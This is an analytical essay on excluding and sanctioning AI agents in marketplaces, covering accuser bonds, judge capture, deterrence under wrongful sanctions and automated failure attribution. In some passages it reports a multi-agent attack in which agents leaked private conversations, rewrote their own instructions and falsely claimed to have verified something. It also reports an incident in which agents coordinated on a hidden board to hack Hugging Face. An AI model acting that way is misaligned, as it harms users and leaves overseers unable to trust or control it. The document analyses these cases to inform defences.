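A group can reduce the risk to honest witnesses by distinguishing false reports from unproven ones. Suppose an accuser forfeits its bond only if the judge finds that the report was false, and the judge finds this for 40% of false reports and 5% of true ones. With the original success rates of 20% and 70%, the bond must exceed 20/0.4 = 50 to deter false reports and stay below 14/0.05 = 280 to keep true ones worthwhile, a much wider range than 25 to 47. This works only for specific accusations, so the rule would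 have to reject claims as vague as Bob's from the start.

All these calculations depend on the judge, who decides which accusers lose their bonds. Many current systems for trade between agents give that power to a single evaluator. According to Mao and colleagues, ERC-8183, a standard for jobs between agents proposed in March 2026, has just three roles: client, provider and evaluator. The values of w and s depend on how often the judge mistakes a framed agent for a guilty one, so an attacker who controls the judge can set both. If false reports succeed 90% of the time, the minimum bond in the illustration is 900, and if they always succeed, no bond is large enough. Honest accusers who reported an attacker with that control would lose their bonds, and the attacker would collect them if forfeited bonds go to the accused.

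## The case for a single sanctioning authority, and the risk of capture

A bond deters false accusers only if the judge is competent and outside the attacker's control. A fourth view therefore favors taking the power to punish away from the members and giving it to one body, such as the platform's operator, a monitor elected by the members, or a panel of people with fixed procedures. Agents could still report one another, but a report would only open a case.

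With a single sanctioning authority, three complaints would no longer be enough to revoke the translation agent's keys in the invented marketplace. An investigator would read the complaints together and could check whether all three files had gone through the same converter, or whether one owner had opened all three buyer accounts. An honest buyer couldn't discover either fact alone. Agents would also lose the downvotes and counter-reports they might use for revenge. But whoever gains control of the authority controls every sanction in the group.

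### What happens when one person does the punishing

In the last round of the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, members of the group with sanctions, which most participants had chosen, contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the group without. The experiment had only 84 participants, so Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023). The result met all their criteria in five laboratories. In Oxford, only 64% of players chose sanctions in the final round, and in Warsaw, those who chose sanctions did not earn significantly higher profits. Because members fined one another, the experiment supports having sanctions but does not show who should impose them.

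Fehr and Williams (2017), in *Creating an Efficient Culture of Cooperation*, tested that more directly. In each of 20 rounds, players chose among four groups. One had no punishment, and in two, members could punish each other. In the fourth, members elected a judge by majority vote every round and shared the cost of the judge's fines. Members of the judge group and one of the peer-punishment groups also stated how much they thought everyone should contribute, and saw the average answer before deciding what to contribute.

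The elected judges almost never fined people for contributing more than average, and from the first round their groups did better than groups without punishment. Hardly anyone chose peer punishment without a stated norm. When a norm was stated, peer punishment stayed popular and led to similarly high contributions, although some antisocial punishment persisted. Some of the benefit people attribute to a central judge may therefore come from having a clear rule.

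How the judge is chosen also matters. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2015) permanently assigned the role to one player. According to Fehr and Williams, a considerable share of these authorities punished above-average contributors, and players liked the arrangement even less than ordinary peer punishment. This design differs from the one with an elected judge in other ways too, so elections may not explain the whole gap.

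Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, compared elected monitors with randomly chosen ones in a public goods game with Ugandan farmers. The sample was 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011). Both kinds of monitor punished in much the same way, but farmers cooperated more under an elected one. This suggests that people contribute more when they regard the authority as legitimate. It is unclear whether AI agents would respond the same way, and their owners, who pay for the sanctions, may not have a vote.

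Elections are also less useful in groups with many uncooperative members. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted people by how they had played an earlier game and put the uncooperative ones together. In these groups, rules with monitoring and high penalties worked when the experimenters imposed them, but not when the group could vote on how to develop them. A marketplace with only a few harmful agents could probably let its members elect a monitor, but one with many harmful agents needs a monitor more and its members are less likely to choose a good one.

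A central authority does not fix bad evidence either. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) put 240 students in groups of five. In some groups, four contributors could fine each other, and in others only the fifth member, chosen at random, could issue fines. Everyone saw reports of the contributions, which were accurate 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Peers punished some above-average contributors, while the central authority did not target them. But as the reports became less accurate, the authority's fines became less systematic.

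Contributions were also no higher under the single authority. At 75% accuracy, they were lower in the second half of the game, though peers had spent more on punishment early on. The single punisher removed most of the spite but still relied on the same faulty reports. An attacker who uses those reports to frame an honest agent can therefore succeed even if the judge isn't spiteful.

A judge who profits from punishment is another problem. *Punishment*, a research review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' sanctions promoted cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, and not if they benefited from the punishment itself. A marketplace that keeps forfeited bonds or fines would give its judges a financial incentive to punish.

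### Forms of capture

Mechanism capture takes several forms. An attacker can capture the voters by registering Sybil identities, acquiring voting tokens or compromising honest agents. It can capture a judge through bribes or threats, or by tampering with the judge's instructions if the judge is an AI model. It can also capture the evidence channel, meaning the logs, witnesses and auditors that a judge relies on, so that an honest judge reaches the wrong verdict. Finally, it can capture the rules and turn something the victim does every day into an offence.

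A firm that captures the rules can get a competitor's agent excluded without making a false accusation. Suppose the marketplace's largest translation firm persuades the operator to admit only agents with a security certificate that costs $50,000 a year. The two-person firm can't afford the certificate, so the operator applies the rule correctly when it excludes that firm's agent.

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of why this happens in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth a great deal to each of a few established firms while costing each customer very little, so the firms have a strong reason to organise and lobby, and the customers have hardly any. Stigler listed control over the entry of new rivals among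 the main things industries want from the state.

Stigler was writing about governments, which firms can reward with votes and money. A marketplace operator faces similar pressure if most of its commission comes from a few large sellers. If it also sells its own agents, it may favour them even if no other firm has captured it.

### When members can bribe the judge

*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna 2018) describes a 2017 experiment in which Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues studied the capture of judges. One player in a public goods game acted as leader and could punish the others. Players could keep their money, put it in the public pool, or offer some to the leader, who could accept it instead of punishing them. Contributions to the pool were 25% lower on average than in the same game without bribes.

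In the basic game, a bribe can benefit both the member who pays it and the leader who takes it. Suppose ten people, including the leader, have $10 each, and the pool triples whatever they put in and divides it equally. A member who contributes $10 gets $3 of it back, so contributing costs $7. A member who keeps the $10 and pays the leader $4 not to punish is $3 better off than by contributing. The leader loses a $3 share of the pool but gains the $4 bribe. The other eight lose $3 each, or $24 in total. Any bribe between $3 and $7 would benefit both the member and the leader here.

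Without bribery, a leader who can punish more severely normally gets people to contribute more. But in the experiment, stronger leaders led to more bribes and lower contributions when bribery was possible. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give a sanctioning authority more power because the agents are dangerous.

Transparency raised contributions when the pool paid well or the leader had real power to punish, though not to the level seen without bribery. When the pool paid little and the leader was weak, transparency made no difference or lowered contributions further. Muthukrishna's explanation is that where nobody objects to bribery, people mainly learn from transparency that everyone pays bribes and how much.

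Players in this game could buy only their own protection. A corrupt judge in a marketplace could also sell convictions, so honest agents might have to pay to avoid being framed. Because of this difference, and because the players were people in Canada, the 25% figure is not an estimate for AI agents.

### Votes weighted by tokens

Many blockchain systems assign one vote to each token rather than to each account. This stops Sybil attacks, because an owner who divides 1,000 tokens among 50 accounts still has only 1,000 votes. But it gives control to whoever can gather enough tokens, including tokens that belong to other people.

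Steem, a blockchain that hosts a social network, elected its validators in this way. The 20 with the most votes ran the network and approved changes to its rules. Each token holder could vote for up to 30 candidates at full weight, so whoever controlled the largest bloc of tokens could fill all 20 places. In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called Tron, bought the company behind Steem's main website. The company owned a large stock of tokens, and many users understood that it would not vote with them. The elected validators feared a takeover and changed the software to freeze those tokens.

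On 2 March, the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with tokens they held, many of which belonged to their customers. The votes replaced all 20 leading validators with Sun's supporters, who lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi soon withdrew their votes, but by then Sun's company could vote with its own tokens.

Both sides then acted against their opponents' property. Many of Sun's critics left for Hive, a copy of the blockchain launched later that month. Hive gave most accounts a balance matching the one they held on Steem, but gave nothing to the company or to several hundred accounts that had voted for Sun's validators. In May, Steem's new validators changed the rules to take 23.6 million tokens from 64 accounts, many of them belonging to Hive supporters.

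It is hard to say who was honest here. The original validators excluded an owner on suspicion, by freezing property that the owner had not yet used to take control. Sun's side could call its takeover a defence against that freeze. Each sanction was valid under the rules the validators enforced at the time, so an outsider checking only for broken rules would have found none. The case does show that whoever controlled the vote could punish opponents without accusing them of anything specific.

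The token UMA raises a similar problem for judges. Its holders vote on disputed questions of fact for other services, including Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. Voters earn a reward for siding with the majority and lose a little for voting against it. Polymarket users bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. In late March, UMA's voters settled the question as "yes", although the two governments had signed nothing.

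Press reports said that one holder cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its clarification of the question but refused refunds. People disagree about whether this was capture. Other holders must have voted the same way, since a quarter of the votes is not a majority, and some may have sincerely read the question differently. But rewarding holders for agreeing with the majority gives small holders a reason to vote as they expect the largest ones to. If a marketplace used such a vote to decide whether an agent was guilty, a few large holders might get the agent excluded without owning most of the tokens.

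### False corroboration

An attacker who can't control the judge may still control whoever the judge asks for confirmation. On the same internal platform as its smear test, Microsoft Research had an attacker register three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted a victim about the same invented audit, in different words and at slightly different times, and named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. Because the attacker controlled all three, checking with the other two gave the victim no independent confirmation.

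Many agents complied. After hearing from all three accounts within eight seconds, one named five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarised each conversation, and added timestamps and message counts. Another added text from the attacker to its own standing instructions. A third reported that it had already completed the verification, but the system's logs contained no sign of this. Some refused, and one wrote that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't report what share of the agents complied.

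The attacker wanted private data, and nobody lost access to anything. But a judge that checks a complaint by contacting the witnesses it names could be fooled in the same way. Suppose a buyer accuses the translation agent of leaking a contract and names two other firms that saw the leak. If the buyer runs both firms, the judge will get two matching confirmations, and its check will look careful. Choosing witnesses from the marketplace's own sales records would be safer, though an attacker could get into those records by making a few purchases in advance.

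The agent that changed its own instructions is a more serious warning for automated judges, because an attacker who can add a sentence to a judge's instructions could influence every later case without inventing new witnesses for each one.

### The Hugging Face attack and majority rule

These attackers all came from outside the group or needed somebody's help, but a group's own agents can also turn harmful together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

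The agents never voted on the attack or on removing anyone, but 700 of the 1,200, or 58%, were attackers. If the agents had belonged to a group that excluded members by majority vote, the attackers could have voted together to expel anyone who objected, and the other 500 could not have removed any attacker. A two-thirds requirement would have protected both the objectors and the attackers from expulsion.

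There may not have been any objectors. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. One agent, in its recorded reasoning, justified continuing by pointing out that its peers were doing it. Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have been easier to persuade than most. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests. The 58% is therefore not an estimate of how many agents would turn harmful in an ordinary marketplace.

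The incident weakens the assumption that honest agents will usually be in the majority. Copies of one model can fail together in the same situation, quickly turning a safe majority into a harmful one. This is a reason to have an authority outside the group. But another copy of the same model may fail in the same way if it serves as that authority, so Anderson recommends monitors that run on different models, ideally from a different family.

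An outside authority must also be able to see what the group is doing. OpenAI once cleared the agents' original message board without realizing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

### How much governance the agents share

Not every group can have a single authority. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers according to the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, called federated, several organisations accept a common set of rules, which they either agree among themselves or take from a mediating party. In the third, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central body and distrust each other by default.

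The table applies these tiers to exclusion. The last column is an inference from the cases above, not part of Reid and colleagues' framework.

| Tier | Who can exclude an agent | Where capture seems most likely |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | That organisation | Its logs, its AI judges, or staff who run the system |
| Federated | The mediating party or a joint body | The rules and judges, through pressure from large members |
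| Open | Each participant, for its own dealings | Token votes and shared ratings |

An organisation can misjudge which tier it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers changes when one of them starts using an agent. A company that thought it governed every agent in its system then has one it can't inspect or switch off, although it can still refuse to deal with it.

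The case for central control is strongest in the first tier. The organisation already has the logs and the power to stop any agent, and it suffers much of the harm from its own mistakes. A vote among its agents would add little and would give attackers another target. In open settings, a central authority would first have to persuade thousands of unrelated owners to accept it, and Steem's history suggests that they might then fight over who controls it.

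The federated tier, which includes the invented marketplace, is the hardest to decide. If the translation agent sells equally through four separate marketplaces, a wrongful exclusion from one costs it a quarter of its sales. If all four use the same authority, one corrupt or mistaken decision eliminates all its sales. But separate authorities let a harmful agent move to the next marketplace after each exclusion. As a compromise, the marketplaces could share evidence and each reach its own verdict, though this protects the agent only if the others examine the evidence instead of copying the first decision.

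A marketplace can make a single authority harder to capture by paying its reviewers a flat salary, keeping those who investigate separate from those who decide, and giving notice of new rules before enforcing them. These precautions would not help much if the marketplace's operator itself wanted to exclude an agent.

Members would then need to be able to leave. In Fehr and Williams's experiment, players could change groups every round at no cost, so a bad judge could quickly lose its members. Most of Steem's users could leave with their balances and posts, because Hive copied these from Steem's public ledger. The translation firm could take its software to another marketplace, but its ratings and its customers' contact details belong to the operator that excluded it.

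## Whether wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence

Groups accept some wrongful exclusions in order to deter misconduct, but these exclusions can also weaken deterrence. An agent that may be excluded however it behaves has less reason to behave well.

### The basic result

Suppose misconduct would gain an agent g, and a sanction would cost it S. Let T be the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. If the agent cheats, it gains g and loses TS on average. If it stays honest, it still loses FS on average. The sanction therefore deters it when

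g < (T − F)S.

The economist Ivan Png showed in 1986 that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, illustrate this with a $50 fine. If courts convict half of all offenders, an offender expects to pay $25, so the fine deters anyone who would gain less than that. If courts also convict one in ten innocent people, an innocent person expects to pay $5. Offending then adds only $20 to the expected fine, so the fine deters only people who would gain less than $20. It would deter the same people if courts convicted 40% of offenders and no innocent people.

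Excluding a given percentage of honest agents weakens deterrence as much as letting the same percentage of harmful agents go. In a group of 980 honest agents and 20 harmful ones, 5% is 49 honest agents or one harmful agent. Letting one more harmful agent go therefore weakens deterrence as much as excluding 49 more honest ones.

### Choosing a threshold for deterrence

Suppose a monitor gives each of those 1,000 agents a suspicion score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for honest agents and on 2 for harmful ones. The group excludes every agent that scores above a set threshold.

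| Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate | Difference | Honest agents excluded | Harmful agents excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 0.48 | 490 | 20 |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 | 155 | 17 |
| 2 | 2% | 50% | 0.48 | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 16% | 0.16 | 1 | 3 |

If an agent loses 100 when excluded, a threshold of 1 deters misconduct worth up to 68 to the agent. Deterrence is strongest at this threshold because an honest agent and a harmful one are equally likely to score 1. Lowering the threshold further raises the false positive rate faster than the true positive rate. Thresholds of 0 and 2 deter equally well, but a threshold of 0 excludes 490 honest agents, compared with 22 at a threshold of 2, so a group can't use deterrence to justify a threshold below 1.

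Even the best threshold for deterrence excludes about nine honest agents for every harmful one, because honest agents are so much more common. The formula for that threshold doesn't include how common harmful agents are, so the threshold would still be 1 if only one agent in the thousand were harmful.

Suppose attackers file false reports that raise every honest agent's score by 1 and leave the harmful agents' scores alone. At threshold 1, the false positive rate rises to 50%, the group excludes 490 honest agents, and the difference in rates halves to 0.34. The best threshold is now 1.5, where the difference is only 0.38 and the group still excludes about 302 honest agents. At threshold 3, the difference only falls from 0.16 to 0.14, though the group excludes 22 honest agents instead of one.

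If the false reports also raised harmful agents' scores by 1, the group could raise its threshold to 2 and get the same results as before. The reports do damage when they make honest agents look more like harmful ones, as happens when a competitor targets honest rivals.

An average false positive rate can hide a large loss of deterrence for some agents. If attackers target 98 of the 980 honest agents, the rate at threshold 1 rises only from 16% to 19%. But each of those 98 faces a 50% risk of exclusion when it behaves well, which halves deterrence for them.

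### What an agent still has to lose

A group might try to restore deterrence with a harsher sanction. In the illustration, an agent would have to lose about 178 from exclusion, instead of 100, to make up for the false reports. But an excluded agent can't lose more than its place in the group is worth, plus any deposit it forfeits. An owner that can register a new identity for a few cents loses even less.

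Harsher sanctions also may not deter as the formula implies. Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* reports a laboratory game in which people could take from others and a third party could punish them. The expected chance of punishment strongly influenced potential takers, but the size of the sanction did not.

Wrongful exclusions also make a place in the group worth less. Suppose the monitor scores every agent afresh each month, an honest agent earns 1 a month, and 1% of the remaining agents leave each month for other reasons. An honest agent can then expect to stay about six months at threshold 1 and about 31 months at threshold 2, so it has much more to lose by cheating at threshold 2.

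| Threshold | Extra gain from one month's cheating that exclusion deters | The same, with false reports against honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |

The best threshold for deterrence is now about 2.5, where the group excludes about six honest agents and six harmful ones in the first month. False reports also do far more damage than in a single round of judgement. Even at the best threshold, they reduce the gain that exclusion can deter from 18.5 to about 4.2. These figures assume that false reports continue every month and that each agent's scores are independent from month to month. If a monitor kept making the same mistake about the same agents, the group would exclude them early and the rest would be fairly safe.

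Exclusion hurts an agent more if other groups hear about it and also refuse to deal with that agent. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, points out that frequent wrongful convictions make criminal records less meaningful. In the single-round illustration, only about 10% of the agents excluded at threshold 1 are harmful, so another marketplace might reasonably admit one. At threshold 3, about 70% are harmful, so a record of exclusion would do an agent much more damage.

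Compensating wrongly excluded agents can strengthen deterrence by reducing what honest agents lose. In *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction*, Fon and Schäfer (2007) argue that compensating wrongly convicted people reduces crime. If the marketplace fully compensated half of the honest agents it excluded at threshold 1, it would deter misconduct worth up to 76 instead of 68. But if it also compensated one in ten of the harmful agents by mistake, the improvement would disappear.

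### Punishment for someone else's act

Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, disputes that wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence, objecting that Png's formula covers only mistakes about what a person did. A speed camera makes that kind of mistake when it misreads a car's speed. It can also misread the number plate and fine the wrong driver, which is a mistake about identity. Drivers risk being fined for another car's speeding whether or not they speed themselves. If the chance of such a fine is f, speeding costs (T + f)S on average and driving legally costs fS. The difference is TS, so f does not affect the decision whether to speed.

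In one version of the translation agent's case, a faulty converter drops clauses from a good translation, and buyers complain just as they would if the agent had left them out. Careful work then protects the agent less, as in Png's formula. In the other version, a competitor with three buyer accounts can file its reports whether the agent translates well or badly. The agent's behaviour doesn't affect this risk, so it works like Lando's mistake about identity, even though no one need have committed the reported misconduct.

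Lando's argument depends on a person being able to receive both fines, and a group can exclude an agent only once. Suppose someone frames the agent with probability f, regardless of how it behaves, and the group also judges its actual conduct with rates T and F. A harmful agent keeps its place with probability (1 − f)(1 − T), and an honest one with probability (1 − f)(1 − F). By staying honest, an agent therefore improves its chance of keeping its place by

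(1 − f)(1 − F) − (1 − f)(1 − T) = (1 − f)(T − F).

Framing with probability f thus multiplies deterrence by 1 − f. If f is 20%, threshold 1 deters misconduct worth up to 55 instead of 68. Similarly, Garoupa and Rizzolli say in a footnote that Lando's result never holds if a person can be convicted of someone else's crime only when they have escaped conviction for their own.

If attackers frame only honest agents, perhaps because these are the strongest competitors, the figure falls a little further, to 51. An agent that cheats is then safer from framing, though it can still be caught for cheating.

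Lando considered that a second sanction may add less deterrence than the first, for example because five more years in prison may not feel as bad as the first five. But he thought the effect would normally be tiny, because few people face a serious risk of wrongful conviction. With a murder rate of 5 per 100,000, even convicting a random person for each murder would give each person only a 5 in 100,000 chance of conviction. His argument doesn't apply to a marketplace where the owner of three cheap accounts can remove any agent they choose.

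Garoupa and Rizzolli mainly object that when a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender goes free. In their example, a 10% risk of conviction for someone else's crime raises an offender's chance of escaping punishment from 50% to 60%, and the fine again deters only those who would gain less than $20. Their model assumes one wrongful conviction for every wrongful acquittal. This assumption is too strict for most groups of agents, where many harmful members go free without anyone else being blamed.

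How much wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence depends on how often the group would otherwise have caught the real offender. Lando roughly estimates an upper limit for ordinary crime. If there were one wrongful conviction for every ten offences, and 30% of those cases would otherwise have led to the real offender, ending wrongful convictions would raise the chance of punishment by only three percentage points. He accepts that the effect may be larger when an offender deliberately sets someone up, but considers this rare.

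Such framing among agents could weaken deterrence more by letting offenders escape than by putting honest agents at risk. Suppose each of the 20 harmful agents in the illustration can shift the blame to an honest one in half the cases where threshold 1 would have caught it. The true positive rate falls from 84% to 42%, and exclusion deters misconduct worth up to 26 instead of 68. The group also wrongly excludes about eight more honest agents, but this raises the false positive rate by less than one percentage point, so nearly all the lost deterrence comes from the offenders who escape.

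Lando also argues that mistakes about the act can make people more careful when they can choose how careful to be. If a speed camera is slightly inaccurate, a driver may stay well below the limit. Agents might likewise avoid anything that looks suspicious, though they could give up useful work by doing so. But when the errors are very large, driving carefully gives little protection, and speeding may become more attractive.

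### What people do when sanctions are unreliable

*Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports experiments in which 192 students in Milan decided whether to steal €10 from another participant and risk a €10 fine. In the first experiment, 48 of them played several versions of the game. When every thief paid the fine and nobody else did, 29% chose to steal. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81% stole. When every thief and half of those who had not stolen paid the fine, 87% stole.

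Under Png's formula, the last two versions should tempt people equally, because stealing leaves a player €5 better off on average in both. The difference in theft was small in the first experiment but larger in another, where 144 different students made one decision each. There, 75% stole when half the thieves escaped, and 92% stole when half the honest players paid.

Rizzolli and Stanca explain the gap by what players stood to lose. Each started with €10, so an unlucky honest player ended with nothing, while a lucky thief ended with €20. Most people care more about having €10 instead of nothing than about having €20 instead of €10. When they changed the starting sums so that players faced the opposite stakes, the gap reversed, and 94% stole when half the thieves escaped, compared with 78% when half the honest players paid. This suggests that people had no special aversion to wrongful punishment,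 and that wrongful punishment weakens deterrence most for people it would leave with little or nothing. A two-person firm with one agent may be in that position, but a company with 50 agents probably isn't.

An error rate of 50% is very high, though, and even without errors the fine only cancelled the gain from stealing. The experiment shows that a high error rate can undo deterrence, but not how much a rate of 2% would weaken it.

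Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016), in *Judicial error and cooperation*, studied errors by an authority that fined people for contributing too little to a public good. Wrongful fines and failures to fine offenders undermined cooperation equally. The earlier working paper, *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (2014), reports that participants who could choose between the two errors preferred to let offenders go unfined. This preference was as strong as it would be if they cared only about earning the most money, so the experiment gave no sign of an added concern for fairness.

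When members punish each other, errors also affect how often people punish. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had 192 participants play ten rounds of the public goods game, with four players and 20 tokens each. Players saw reports of each other's contributions that were accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. The other reports showed a random number. A player could spend one token to take three from someone else.

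Players punished more often when the reports were less accurate. They punished in 13% of possible cases with accurate reports, 18% at 90% accuracy and 25% at 50%. The researchers had expected the opposite. Each punishment was somewhat milder when the reports were poor, but total spending on punishment still rose.

When reports were 90% accurate, players contributed 16.4 tokens, almost as much as the 16.8 they contributed with perfect reports. When reports were 50% accurate, they contributed 11.3 tokens, not significantly more than the 8.8 in groups with equally inaccurate reports and no punishment. The groups with punishment also earned less, 31.2 tokens a round compared with 35.3, because players kept paying to punish one another without getting much cooperation in return.

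Those random reports could make a free-rider look generous or a generous player look like a free-rider. Ambrus and Greiner (2011), in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, isolated false positives. Their 339 participants in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, and each round a player contributed all 20 tokens or none. In some groups, a contribution had a 10% chance of appearing to the others as no contribution, but a failure to contribute always appeared correctly. Some groups could not punish. In others, each token a player spent on punishment took either three or six tokens from the target, depending on the group.

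| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% false records | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, 10% false records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Three tokens for one | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Six tokens for one | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

Ambrus and Greiner found that punishment still raised contributions when some records were false. But with false records, players who could give up one token to take three from another player earned less than those who could not punish at all. This loss was significant in a regression, though not in a simpler comparison of group averages. Harsher punishment raised contributions enough to bring earnings back to roughly the level without punishment. Players who had contributed and were punished anyway became less likely to contribute in the next round.

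Consistent with the formula, a fairly small false positive rate weakened deterrence in these experiments without destroying it. The larger loss came from the punishment itself, which the formula leaves out. In both experiments, though, players chose whom to punish, so the number of wrongful punishments depended on their choices as well as on the false records. In a follow-up, *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019), group members voted on punishments instead. Voting raised both cooperation and earnings, even when players could not observe contributions perfectly, mainly because it curbed antisocial punishment. An attacker with enough Sybil identities would presumably remove that advantage.

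### Deterring, removing and being fair

No single threshold is best for every purpose. In the single-round illustration, deterrence is strongest at a threshold of 1, regardless of how many harmful agents there are or how much damage they do.

If the group only wants to remove dangerous members, both of those numbers matter. Under the rule for a single exclusion, with 20 harmful agents in 1,000, the best threshold is also about 1 if a harmful agent does 50 times as much damage as an honest one does good. It is about 2.1 if a harmful agent does only five times as much. If a harmful agent does 500 times as much, the threshold falls slightly below 0, and the group would exclude more than half of its honest agents. The aim of removing harmful agents can therefore justify a very low threshold in cases where deterrence can't.

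Fairness to honest agents usually requires a stricter threshold. Grechenig and colleagues cite the English jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally as a ratio, this means a threshold just under 3, at which the group misses about 16 or 17 harmful agents and wrongly excludes one or two honest ones. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred to one, which would put the threshold just above 3.5. At a threshold of 3, exclusion deters misconduct only if it is worth 16 or less, which is under a quarter of the maximum.

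Fairness and deterrence conflict much less when the group judges its members every month. Deterrence then peaks at about 2.5, and a threshold of 3 keeps nearly three-quarters of that peak. A group whose members expect to stay for years can therefore protect honest agents without losing much deterrence, if harmful agents also value staying.

A group could also use a different sanction for each purpose. Suppose it fines agents 60 if they score above 1 and also excludes those above 3, with exclusion still costing 100. Together these sanctions would deter misconduct worth up to about 57. The group would wrongly exclude about one honest agent instead of 155, but it would still fine 155.

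Grechenig and colleagues argue that a group should impose the full sanction when its information is good enough, and otherwise no sanction rather than a milder one. In their experiment, players punished more mildly when reports were poor, and this didn't prevent the losses. But those players also punished more often, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen under a rule that fixed both the threshold and the fine.

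### Whether AI agents respond to expected sanctions

The formula assumes that someone, perhaps the agent's owner if it has one, compares the likely consequences of cheating and honesty. An owner with 90 agents can see how often the group excludes the honest ones, while an owner with one agent has to guess. Deterrence depends on these beliefs, which can be wrong. Rizzolli and Stanca mention an argument by Isaac Ehrlich that wrongful convictions may even deter crime if would-be offenders assume that the convicted were guilty. This effect would be weaker if the owners of framed agents publicly defended them.

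An agent might also respond on its own to rules in its instructions or to penalties it has received, though the evidence is mixed. In games run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, some reasoning models wrote that they would earn more by contributing nothing, so they were at least comparing payoffs. But in the simulated markets where Yang, Wang and colleagues tested CARP, a lower reputation hardly changed how much sellers lied until they were told in a note to reconsider. An agent may be able to work out an expected sanction when asked, but still not consider it during ordinary work.

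Researchers could usefully test an AI agent with Rizzolli and Stanca's game by telling it the exact chance of a fine if it steals and if it doesn't, and varying each chance separately. If the agent never stole, even when half of honest players were fined, something other than the fine would be keeping it honest, and wrongful sanctions would not make it less honest through Png's mechanism. If it stole only when theft had the higher expected payoff, the formula would describe it better than it describes people, 29% of whom stole when they had nothing to gain on average.

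Training could make agents respond to sanctions without any such calculation. If a developer rewards an agent for its earnings in a marketplace, and sanctions there reduce those earnings, they lower the average reward for cheating by (T − F)S relative to honesty. Wrongful sanctions would then make training discourage cheating less, just as they weaken deterrence. A developer who knows which acts in training were harmful can avoid this by penalising only those acts. But training can also reward an agent for escaping detection, which lowers the true positive rate over time.

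Even if individual agents learn nothing, selection may make the group more or less honest. Suppose owners replace excluded agents with copies of the survivors, copying higher earners more often. At threshold 1, 84% of honest agents survive a round and 16% of harmful ones do, so the harmful agents' share grows only if their survivors earn more than 5.3 times as much as surviving honest agents. With the false reports from the earlier illustration, just over three times as much is enough. If owners re-register excluded agents under new names, exclusion doesn't affect which agents remain.

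## Whether judges can tell a framed agent from a guilty one

The thresholds in the last section depend on a monitor whose scores separate honest agents from harmful ones. In a group of AI agents, that monitor may be another language model that reads the logs after something goes wrong and identifies a culprit. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they mostly test whether the model can tell who made a mistake or who attacked the team. That is easier than telling whether somebody arranged the evidence against the agent that looks guilty.

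### How often automated judges name the right agent

The usual starting point is Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it went wrong, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The work took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

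In Who&When, experts marked one agent as responsible for each failure. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and no method found the right step in more than 14.2%. Because the judge also names one agent per failure, 53.5% is both its recall (the share of guilty agents it names) and its precision (the share of named agents that are guilty). Nearly half of the best method's accusations therefore fell on an agent the experts had not blamed, although nobody was trying to mislead the judge. The judges were models from 2025 or earlier.

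Newer judges do much better, at least on attacks. The auditor that Laws and colleagues built for delegated tasks blamed the malicious agent in 98% of cases. Its precision was 83%, because the signature and hash checks flagged an honest agent along with each attacker they caught. On the nine kinds of attack left to a language model, precision and recall were both about 97%.

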